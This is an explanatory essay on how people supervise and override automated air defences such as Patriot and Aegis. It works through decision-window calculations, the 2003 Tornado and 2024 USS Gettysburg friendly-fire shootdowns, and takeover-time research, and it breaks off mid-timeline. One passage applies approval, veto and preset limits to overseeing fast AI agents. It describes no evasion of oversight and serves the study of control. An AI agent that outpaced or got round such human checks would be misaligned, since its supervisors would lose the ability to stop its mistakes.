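# Human override of automated air defences and what it shows about supervising fast AI agents

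## How automated air defences fire, and where a person can stop them

Automated air defences rely mostly on computers to find, identify and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Engineers automated them because an attacking missile can arrive minutes, and sometimes seconds, after it first appears on radar. Armed forces still post people beside these weapons, partly to catch mistakes such as an attack on a friendly jet that the computer has taken for an enemy missile. The practical question is what a person needs to stop a fast machine's mistake.

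Three American systems matter most for understanding how automated air defences fire and where a person can stop them. One is Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, which 18 countries operate, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Patriot battery has one radar, a control cabin on a truck, a power plant and several launchers. The first versions fired only at aircraft; later ones also attack ballistic and cruise missiles.

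Aegis is the combat system of the U.S. Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a powerful radar to computers that track many aircraft and missiles at once and direct the ship's missiles against them. The crew can choose how much of this work is automated.

Close-in guns such as Phalanx are a ship's last defence. Phalanx has a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun and its own radars on a single mount. It can find, track and fire on an incoming missile in the final seconds of its approach without further command.

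The main failures on record are four shootdowns. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 in 2024. All but the first were friendly fire, which means mistakenly attacking one's own or allied forces.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing on it. This sequence is easiest to follow in Patriot, because the Army's manuals from 1987 to about 2000 are public. The Army has since changed the software and firing procedures, so some details below are out of date.

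In a Patriot battery, detection starts with a radar whose antenna stays still while a computer in the control cabin steers its beam electronically. During an air battle, that cabin is the only part of the battery that is staffed, according to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987). An officer and an enlisted assistant sit at two consoles, and a third soldier runs communications. They can affect detection only broadly, by pointing the radar, narrowing the area it covers, or switching off its transmitter.

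Once the radar detects an object, the computer keeps a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. Every later step relies on the track, which can be wrong about the object. Radar interference also sometimes produces tracks where there is no object. An operator who doubts a track can select it on the screen, read its data, look at the object's recorded path and drop the track.

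The computer then classifies the track, which means judging what kind of object it represents, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal). Patriot does this by comparing the object's flight with criteria that people programmed beforehand, as the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains. Much of the human influence over classification therefore comes before the battle, when people set the criteria.

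To determine whose object it has detected, the battery uses a further check called identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends a radio challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used both an unencrypted form, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or the battery may not have loaded the right codes. Yet Patriot counted silence towards a hostile classification, according to the Ministry of Defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, judged that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the Iraq war and noted that training exercises had already exposed the problem.

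An operator can send a fresh IFF challenge or assign an identity by hand. The crew can also set identification to automatic or manual, separately from the firing mode. A crew could therefore approve every shot and still rely on the computer to label targets as hostile.

The rules of engagement set out when a crew may fire. Part of them appears on the console as a setting with three positions, which the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) defines. Under "weapons hold" the battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as a friend. Moving from tight to free therefore makes an unknown aircraft a permissible target. Even weapons hold allows self-defence, so the crew may still fire at a friendly aircraft if the computer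 has classified it as a missile coming at the battery.

With identities and rules in place, the computer ranks the threats and picks the order in which to attack them. In semi-automatic mode, the system then waits for the operator's command to engage, while in automatic mode it proceeds without one. In both modes, the computer sends a launch command to the chosen launcher, which loads guidance data into the missile and fires it.

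*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, roughly estimates how long this sequence takes in a ballistic missile attack. It gives 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the launch and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the missile. Only the crew's part varies much.

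After a Patriot missile launches, the ground computer steers it towards the target. Older Patriot missiles also rely on the ground during the final approach. They pick up radar energy reflected from the target and send what they receive back to the battery, which works out the corrections. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes a two-way data link that stays open throughout the flight. The link can carry a self-destruct command, which gives the crew a last chance to intervene.

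The console of the 1990s had three buttons for stopping an attack on a single target, and their names are easy to confuse. "Engage hold" blocks automatic launches against that target. "Cease fire" stops the engagement but lets any missile already in the air fly on. "Hold fire" stops the engagement and destroys any missile in flight. An operator who has seconds to save an aircraft after launch needs to press "hold fire", but most people would think of "cease fire" first.

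A blunter option is to put the launchers on standby, which stops them from firing. But if the system is still in automatic mode with a target waiting, returning a launcher to ready status will make it fire.

### Approval, veto and preset limits

The two engagement modes correspond to two ways of supervising any fast machine. In an approval mode, such as Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system acts only if a person authorises it, and military writers describe the operator as "in the loop". In a veto mode, such as Patriot's automatic mode, the system acts unless a person stops it, and the operator is "on the loop". Bertuccelli calls these management by consent and management by exception, terms from engineering psychology.

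Approval mode and veto mode differ most clearly when the operator does nothing, whether because they are confused, distracted or cut off from headquarters. With the same radar, track and crew, the missile stays on the launcher in approval mode but launches in veto mode.

The third form of supervision is preset limits, which are bounds on place, time, target or action that people set before the system runs. A Patriot crew enters many of these by keyboard when it sets up the battery, including the areas to watch, target priorities and launch zones. The weapons hold, tight and free settings and the classification criteria also act as limits. Policy can impose limits too. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, since replaced, permitted human-supervised weapons to select and attack targets for the local defence of manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks,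 but excluded people as targets.

Real systems mix the three forms. A battery in automatic mode still operates inside its preset limits, and a crew can approve shots against aircraft while leaving missiles to the computer. Patriot's design gave crews little room for such mixing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the computer's decision process. A contractor's engineer told him that the designers had adapted this logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s, in which people gave a single permission at the start and the computer then ran the battle.

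Official definitions do not establish whether an operator can use a veto in practice. The current American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons to include those "designed to allow operators to override operation of the weapon system" that can otherwise attack without further input, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023). Because the definition depends on what the design allows, a weapon can meet it even if its operator has two seconds to act and a blank screen. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the directive distinguishes these supervised weapons from those with the human "out of the loop", but there is little practical difference if the supervisor cannot intervene.

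The directive's wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a revision within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a later version. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that people routinely conflate the official categories. "Approval", "veto" and "preset limits" are safer terms because each describes what the machine does when nobody intervenes.

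They also apply outside the military. An AI agent is an AI model that completes a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as reading files, running programs, sending messages or changing a database. Each step depends on the result of the last. The agent's operator can require a person's permission before certain actions, let it run while someone watches and can interrupt it, or restrict in advance which files and accounts it can reach. An agent can take many steps in the time a person needs to read one, so its supervisor has the same problem as the Patriot officer, who must recognise a mistake and stop it before it takes effect. How far the evidence from weapons applies to agents is a separate question, because an agent's mistakes and surroundings differ from a missile battery's.

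### Four tests of a meaningful override

An override is a person's action that prevents, stops or reverses what the system would otherwise do. Installing a button does not guarantee that anyone can override the system. An override could work only if the system passes all of four tests, because doing well on one does not make up for failing another.

The first requirement is enough time, measured by the decision window, which runs from the moment a person could first judge the action to the last moment a stop would work. Detection is a poor starting point for measuring this window, because a new dot on a radar screen may give the operator nothing to judge. Better information makes the window start earlier, and a self-destruct command extends it past launch.

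The supervisor also needs independent information, because a person can correct the computer only by knowing something it has missed or misread. If the screen wrongly shows a hostile missile, and everything on it comes from the same radar and the same classification, checking the screen won't reveal the mistake. A radio call from an air controller or a track from another unit's radar could contradict it. One way to test for independent information is to ask whether anything the supervisor sees would look different if the machine were wrong.

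The third test is whether a person has both the authority to stop an engagement and a working stop control, meaning the switch, command or procedure that puts the override into effect. A person can have one without the other. A Patriot battery normally answers to a battalion headquarters, which has its own consoles and can override an engagement, so the person who knows of the mistake may not have the authority to stop the shot. Even a person with that authority may press a button that does less than they think.

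These three tests are needed because a person can stop a mistake only by recognising it and acting on it before it is too late. The investigations of the 2003 shootdowns showed the need for a fourth test, that the person be attentive and trained to doubt the machine. Otherwise, they may not intervene even with the time, the facts and a working button.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure in Iraq was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It called for changes to software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. In Hawley's experience, an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whichever mode is selected. He reports that officials have treated the requirement for "positive human control" as met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control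 station". Hawley has a stake in the argument, because in 1992 he had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode, but the Board's findings on training and trust are consistent with his view.

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most harmful, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, scored only 3.0, near the bottom.

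That low score seems to conflict with the Board's finding about trust. Training may have improved since 2003, or crews may be poor judges of their own trust in the equipment. The interviews give some support to the second explanation, because the warrant officers who serve as Patriot's tactical and technical specialists worried about automation bias more than the other soldiers did. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, but Drzymala and colleagues suspected that soldiers who know the system better are more likely to see the danger of trusting it.

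## Working out how much time the supervisor has

Anyone who knows a few distances and speeds can estimate in advance how long a supervisor will have. An air-defence crew facing an incoming missile must launch early enough for its own missile, the interceptor, to hit the target at a safe distance. Tracking the target and carrying out the launch use up part of the time before that deadline. The rest is the decision window, in which a person can think:

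decision window = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ target speed − interceptor flight time − tracking time − time to act

Detection range is the distance at which the radar first picks up the target, and minimum intercept range is the closest the crew can let it come. The total time available is the distance between the two divided by the target's speed. The interceptor needs some of that time to reach the target. Tracking time is how long the radar and computer take to build and classify a track. Time to act runs from the person's decision to the launch.

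Suppose a radar detects a missile at 25 km, the crew must hit it at least 5 km away, the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, and tracking and acting together take 15 seconds. These numbers don't describe any particular weapon.

| | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 20 km | 69.0 s | 23.5 s |
| Interceptor flight time (5 km) | −5.6 s | −5.6 s |
| Tracking and acting | −15.0 s | −15.0 s |
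| Decision window | about 48 s | about 3 s |

The 850 m/s missile is about three times as fast but leaves the crew only about a sixteenth of the time, because the same 20.6 seconds of flight, tracking and acting are subtracted from a much shorter total. At about 970 m/s no time is left, and a person can no longer approve each shot in time.

The formula also helps in deciding what to improve. Against the 850 m/s missile, detecting it 10 km further out adds about 12 seconds, and taking 5 seconds off tracking and acting raises the window from 3 seconds to 8. A faster interceptor helps much less, since even an instantaneous one would add under 6 seconds. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the missile flies straight at the defenders at constant speed and that one shot is enough. A crew that wants time for a second shot has to fire the first sooner.

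The formula gives the latest useful moment to fire, which is the crew's deadline in approval mode. In veto mode the crew has only until the computer launches, and a computer that fires as soon as it has a valid target may launch long before it needs to. The formula could then give the supervisor 48 seconds when they actually have almost none. The self-destruct command adds some time, but no more than the interceptor's flight time.

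Ballistic missiles seem to allow much longer, but the crew can't use the whole flight. Bertuccelli gives flight times of 3 to 4 minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and 6 to 7 minutes for its Al Hussein. Subtracting Bertuccelli's 40 seconds for detection and launch preparation from an Al Samoud's flight leaves 140 to 200 seconds. The interceptor's own flight takes up some of that, and hitting the missile high up, earlier in its descent, shortens the window further. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition wanted high intercepts in 2003 because it feared chemical warheads.

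Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for people to take part in directly. Bertuccelli's estimate that the crew has up to a minute is compatible with that view if the crew only has to accept or reject a target. A person may be able to do that in a minute without being able to work out the intercept by hand.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry. The missile hit the jet, serial number ZG710, at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London) and killed its pilot and navigator. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 5,500 metres.

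The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire on one in self-defence, so they launched.

The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad, covering such missiles from all over the world. The jet's flight matched those criteria once it started descending towards the base. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

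The missing IFF reply came from a fault on the aircraft, most likely a failed power supply. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to suspect a fault. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. If the transponder failed early in the flight, other people had far longer than a minute to notice.

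The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

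The Ministry of Defence reports that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire for longer would probably have been enough, without anyone having to identify the aircraft, although the inquiry did not say how much longer. However, the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and engage early.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot side:

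- the classification criteria
- the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles
- firing doctrine and training
- the battery's isolation from headquarters
- its IFF procedures

The other three were the aircraft's faulty IFF, flight routes planned without considering where the Patriot batteries were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Nearly all of these problems existed before the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen. The crew had one minute to make up for mistakes that others had had much longer to correct.

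*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operator training did not cover it.

American investigators also concluded that the crew had followed the rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they found no negligence and that no one faced charges or discipline. American officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British explanation is more convincing, because a broken transponder was a foreseeable fault and several of the other factors determined whether it would be fatal.

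McCarthy's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looks further up the chain of command. He used a method called CAST, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. The analyst asks what each level of an organisation should have done to control a danger, and why it seemed reasonable at the time not to, rather than looking for a broken part or a person to blame. McCarthy worked from the published British and American reports, so he adds reasoning but no new evidence about the night.

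McCarthy found that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, and had no backup when it failed. Radio messages relayed through the other battery took so long that the crew probably could not have reached headquarters and learned the truth before they had to decide. He had no measurement of that delay, so this is a judgement, though a plausible one.

The missing equipment was also only part of the explanation. The crew could have obtained the Mode 1 codes from another source and typed them in. The radio relay was too slow for an emergency, but headquarters could have used it to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria well before any aircraft was in danger. Commanders had knowingly let the battery operate without its data link because they wanted to protect nearby troops from missiles. McCarthy found it unclear whether headquarters had considered the risk to friendly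 aircraft.

It is doubtful that having the Mode 1 codes would have helped, although both McCarthy and the British inquiry treat their absence as a lost safeguard. If a power failure silenced the whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge any more than it answered Mode 4.

The remedies mostly move checks to a time when nobody is under pressure. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF with a real challenge after take-off, and changing the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. McCarthy added that the challenge should be repeated whenever a new controller takes charge of the aircraft, and that routes for returning aircraft should avoid missile batteries.

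### What "autonomous" meant, and who fired

The word "autonomous" can mislead readers of the accounts of this case. The British inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor. It meant that the battery was cut off from battalion headquarters, with its crew at their consoles, not that the computer acted alone. McCarthy uses the word in the same way, for a battery with no external data link. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* repeats the phrase in a list of causes without explaining it, and many readers of an article about AI will misunderstand it.

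Sources also disagree about whether a person fired. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, and U.S. Central Command also described the crew as firing. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the computer's identification and authorised the shot. He wrongly gives the date as 24 March, but that error has no bearing on the firing mode.

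Other sources point to automatic mode. According to Bertuccelli's slides, the shootdowns were "believed to be in this mode". Hawley, who had read documents from the official inquiries, blames both Patriot shootdowns on the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode. MIT Technology Review also reported that the American batteries were set to a high degree of automation, but it based this on the Defense Science Board's remark that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". That remark describes American batteries in general and does not establish how this battery was set.

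The better evidence favours a human decision to fire. The British inquiry had witness statements from both countries and exchanged information with the U.S. Army's investigators. Its finding about what would have happened "if the crew had delayed firing" makes most sense if the crew controlled the launch. However, people sometimes say a crew "fired" a weapon left in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

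The answer affects what the crew needed to do in their minute. In approval mode, the Tornado would probably have survived if they had waited. In automatic mode, the missile would have launched unless they decided that the computer was wrong and blocked the engagement in time.

### How long people need to regain control

Many studies have measured how long drivers of automated cars take to step in when the automation reaches its limits. In these cars, the driver can read or watch a film while the car drives itself. When the car meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has a limited number of seconds to resume control. Researchers call these seconds the time budget, which corresponds roughly to a decision window.

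*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at another task.

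The average of under three seconds measures only how quickly drivers began to respond. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect from a small turn of the steering wheel or a press on the brake. A driver who swerved into another car after two seconds would still record a short takeover time. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the 129-study analysis, point out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis covered how fast people took over but not how well.

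Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer, so a time budget based on the average will be too short for some. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency (Claims Journal, 2017), and designers should allow for the full range. Response times also depend on the setting. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers had reported, well below the average from the research literature.

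People take longer to understand a situation than to react to it. In one simulator study summarised in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), drivers looked up from their other task after about half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3. In another, few drivers got safely through a hazard with 2 seconds' warning, but they did considerably better with 5 or 8.

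The simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who drove the whole way themselves with drivers who had to take over from the automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a place where a hidden hazard might emerge. Those who took over needed at least 8 seconds to spot a possible pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite a similar figure from earlier research, about 7 seconds for drivers who had been looking at something else.

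Lu, Coster and de Winter designed an experiment to find out what people learn in each extra second. They showed 34 people animated clips of the view from the driver's seat on a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around the driver's car. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

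People located the cars more accurately after watching longer clips, with accuracy levelling off at around 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. People could therefore learn the layout of a scene fairly quickly while remaining unsure how it was changing. A Patriot operator needs to know both, because an object's movement helps distinguish a landing jet from an attacking missile.

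A real supervisor would probably take longer than these participants, who were all aged 20 to 31, knew a clip was coming and had no other task to drop first. However, the participants had to reproduce the scene from memory, which is harder than reading a live display. The exact times do not apply to air-defence operators, who look at symbols and data where drivers look at a road, but the gap between acting and understanding probably does.

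It also appears in control rooms, on a much larger scale. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the automatic safety systems and the operators had all responded within 13 seconds. Scharre recounts that the operators took 8 minutes to discover that one crucial valve was closed, and 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They acted quickly but could not tell from their instruments what was wrong, because one indicator had failed and a repair tag hid another.

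Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes much too long. They describe this as a general pattern across studies and do not give a best length. One reason for the decline is that a driver who gets a very early request may see no danger and take it for a false alarm.

### What a minute can buy

By the standard of these experiments, a minute is long enough to read a display, compare a few tracks and think about them, so the Tornado shootdown was not simply too fast for people to handle. But the crew may not have been able to use the full minute. The Army general who asked for a study of the shootdowns described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley takes this to mean that the crew spent the minute scrambling to catch up with events, since people who have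 only been monitoring a system are slow to notice trouble and regain control.

Even a calm crew would have had few useful checks available. A second IFF challenge would almost certainly have gone unanswered again, and a call to headquarters would probably have taken too long. The crew could have looked at the object's recorded path, which might have shown it flying more like an aircraft before its descent, but they would have had to know what difference to look for. Waiting for new radar data was the best option because it needed neither outside help nor a correct guess.

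Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. An anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar, close to the crew. A crew can limit that risk by waiting no longer than the decision window, since by definition it can still intercept the target until the window ends. Firing earlier protects against a miss or a wrong estimate of the deadline, but it gives up the chance to see the target change course. A sensible procedure could make crews use most of a one-minute window on an ambiguous track, but they can't learn much by waiting when the window is 3 seconds.

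That kind of procedure would look pointless if the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, as *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states. The British inquiry put the time to decide at about one minute, and its figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had direct access to witnesses and investigators.

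ARI wants the U.S. Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that time beyond about 7 seconds brings diminishing returns. It cites Lu, Coster and de Winter's experiment in support, but in that experiment knowledge of the layout levelled off only at 7 to 12 seconds, and knowledge of speeds had not levelled off at 20 seconds. ARI itself describes 5 seconds as a bare minimum that cannot guarantee meaningful oversight.

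The proposal would also exempt defensive weapons that must fire without delay. Some such exemption is unavoidable, because a compulsory 5-second pause would outlast the 3-second window for the 850 m/s missile in the example above, and the interceptor would launch too late. But the rule would then not protect people from mistakes by the fastest weapons, whose supervisors have the least time to catch them.

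## Checking what the supervisor can see

Even a full minute is little use to a supervisor if everything on the screen depends on the computer's mistake. If the console shows only the symbol for an incoming missile, the supervisor has to accept or reject it based on how often such symbols have been right before.

The track's speed, height and recorded path give an operator more evidence, and may show that a supposed missile is slowing down to land. An operator can use these measurements to catch a mistake in how the computer interpreted them, but not a mistake in the measurements themselves, such as an IFF reply from one aircraft that the computer has attached to another aircraft's track. To catch that kind of mistake, the operator needs a source that doesn't share the fault.

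### How often an alarm is real

Even without a second source, a supervisor can know the base rate, meaning how common real missiles are among all the objects that might set off an alarm. For Patriot in Iraq in 2003, it can be estimated from figures the Defense Science Board published. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. That is roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

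Assume that the system recognises all nine missiles and also mistakes some fraction of the friendly flights for missiles. Then:

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × fraction of friendly flights misclassified)

| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
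| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

Even if a computer handled 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, more than four in five of its missile alarms in this war would have been false, because the 0.1% error rate applies to a huge number of friendly aircraft.

Nobody has published Patriot's misclassification rate. The batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, or about 1 in 20,000 flights, but that is a minimum because crews may have rejected other false alarms. Patriot was not assigned to engage aircraft in that war. The two jets became targets only because the system misclassified them as missiles, in the F/A-18's case as a ballistic missile. Two of the eleven targets, or 18%, were therefore friendly, and the other nine were real missiles.

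The table also counts only one chance of misclassification per flight, but many batteries could see the same flight. The coalition had about 60 batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". Suppose ten batteries see each flight and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of misclassifying it. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is then about 1 in 1,000. Because the number of enemy missiles stays at nine, the share of objects classified as threatening that are really missiles drops from 69% to 18%.

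That calculation assumes that the batteries' errors are independent. A jet with a broken transponder can't identify itself to any of them, so they would tend to be wrong about the same few flights. Fewer aircraft would be in danger than calculated, but a battery that asked its neighbour for confirmation would often get the same wrong answer.

The share of alarms that are real is far higher than the wartime average during a missile raid, and far lower beside a friendly airfield on a quiet night. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on the average and needs to know what is flying nearby at the time, which usually means knowing the flight plan.

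### What makes a second source independent

A second source is independent if it is no more likely to be wrong about an object when the first source is wrong about it. In one case in the table, there are 50 alarms, of which nine are real missiles and 41 are friendly jets. To see how much independence matters, suppose a second source correctly confirms 95% of the real missiles. The rates here are invented for illustration.

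| | Independent source | Source with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles confirmed, out of 9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Friendly jets wrongly confirmed, out of 41 | 4.1 (10%) | 36.9 (90%) |
| Chance that a confirmed alarm is real | 68% | 19% |

Confirmation from the independent source raises the chance that an alarm is real from 18% to 68%. If that source contradicts the alarm, the object is almost certainly friendly. Confirmation from the other source is nearly worthless, although it recognises real missiles just as well. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this difference, because the two sources differ on only 41 of 41,000 flights. Testers have to check how a second source performs on the cases the first one gets wrong.

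Two sources can share a weakness even if their sensors work differently. Their data may pass through the same program or radio network on the way to the screen, or the people reading the data may start from the same false assumption. People watching the same display also share a weakness, however many there are, because they all see the same error.

In 2003 many batteries had no second source. The Defense Science Board found that the radio links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there", though people tend to assume that air-defence systems routinely share data in this way. A battery could be "very much alone", as the crew that fired on the Tornado was without its data link. The weakness affected pilots too, and an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site.

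The Board wanted the military to fix Mode 4 and said it was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to repair such a well-known defect. It also recommended safe return corridors, which are routes set aside for friendly aircraft coming home. A corridor provides independent evidence, because a jet with a dead transponder can still fly along it. It works only if the crew on the ground know where it is, and an enemy who learned the route could use it too.

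Better networks make a battery less isolated, but they can also spread errors. If one unit mislabels a track and shares the label, several screens will show the same wrong label without anyone having checked it. By 2024 the U.S. Navy had replaced Mode 4 with a newer encrypted IFF, Mode 5, and had connected its ships and aircraft through a data network called Link 16. Shukla (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that every unit involved in that year's friendly-fire shootdown had both.

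### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, as an Aegis crew had mistaken Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacker in 1988. One missile destroyed a jet and the other narrowly missed. The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, with U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The investigation report is 152 pages long, according to Marine Corps Times, and the Navy blacked out much of the public version.

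The Truman's strike group (the carrier and its escorts) had entered the Red Sea on 14 December to protect shipping from the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Gettysburg joined it there on 18 December. The cruiser was in charge of air and missile defence for the whole group, so its picture of the sky mattered to every other ship.

On the night of the shootdown, the group carried out its first strike on Houthi positions, and the Houthis responded with missiles and drones sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a U.S. official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

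Accounts give different dates and times for the shootdown, mostly because the investigators used Zulu time, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time. Red Sea local time was three hours ahead, so 23:25 Zulu on 21 December was 2:25 a.m. on 22 December. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* uses the earlier date. U.S. Central Command used the later one in a statement reproduced in The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024). That article also quotes a Navy official's estimate of about 3 a.m., and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives "shortly before 2 a.m.," each about half an hour off.

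The sequence below combines the times in Shukla and Marine Corps Times, which differ by about a minute on the first launch.

| Zulu time, 21 December | Local time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:15 | 9:15 p.m. | Gettysburg loses its Link 16 connection |
| Just after 21:00 | Just after midnight | The connection returns |
| 21:51 | 12:51 a.m. | The last of the strike aircraft are back on the carrier; other jets are still flying |
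| 23:23 | 2:23 a.m. | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | 2:24 or 2:25 a.m. | Gettysburg fires the first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | | Gettysburg fires the second missile |
| 23:25 | 2:25 a.m. | An officer on the strike group's staff notices friendly tracks |
| Almost 23:30 | Almost 2:30 a.m. | The staff's duty officer has still not ordered anyone to hold fire |

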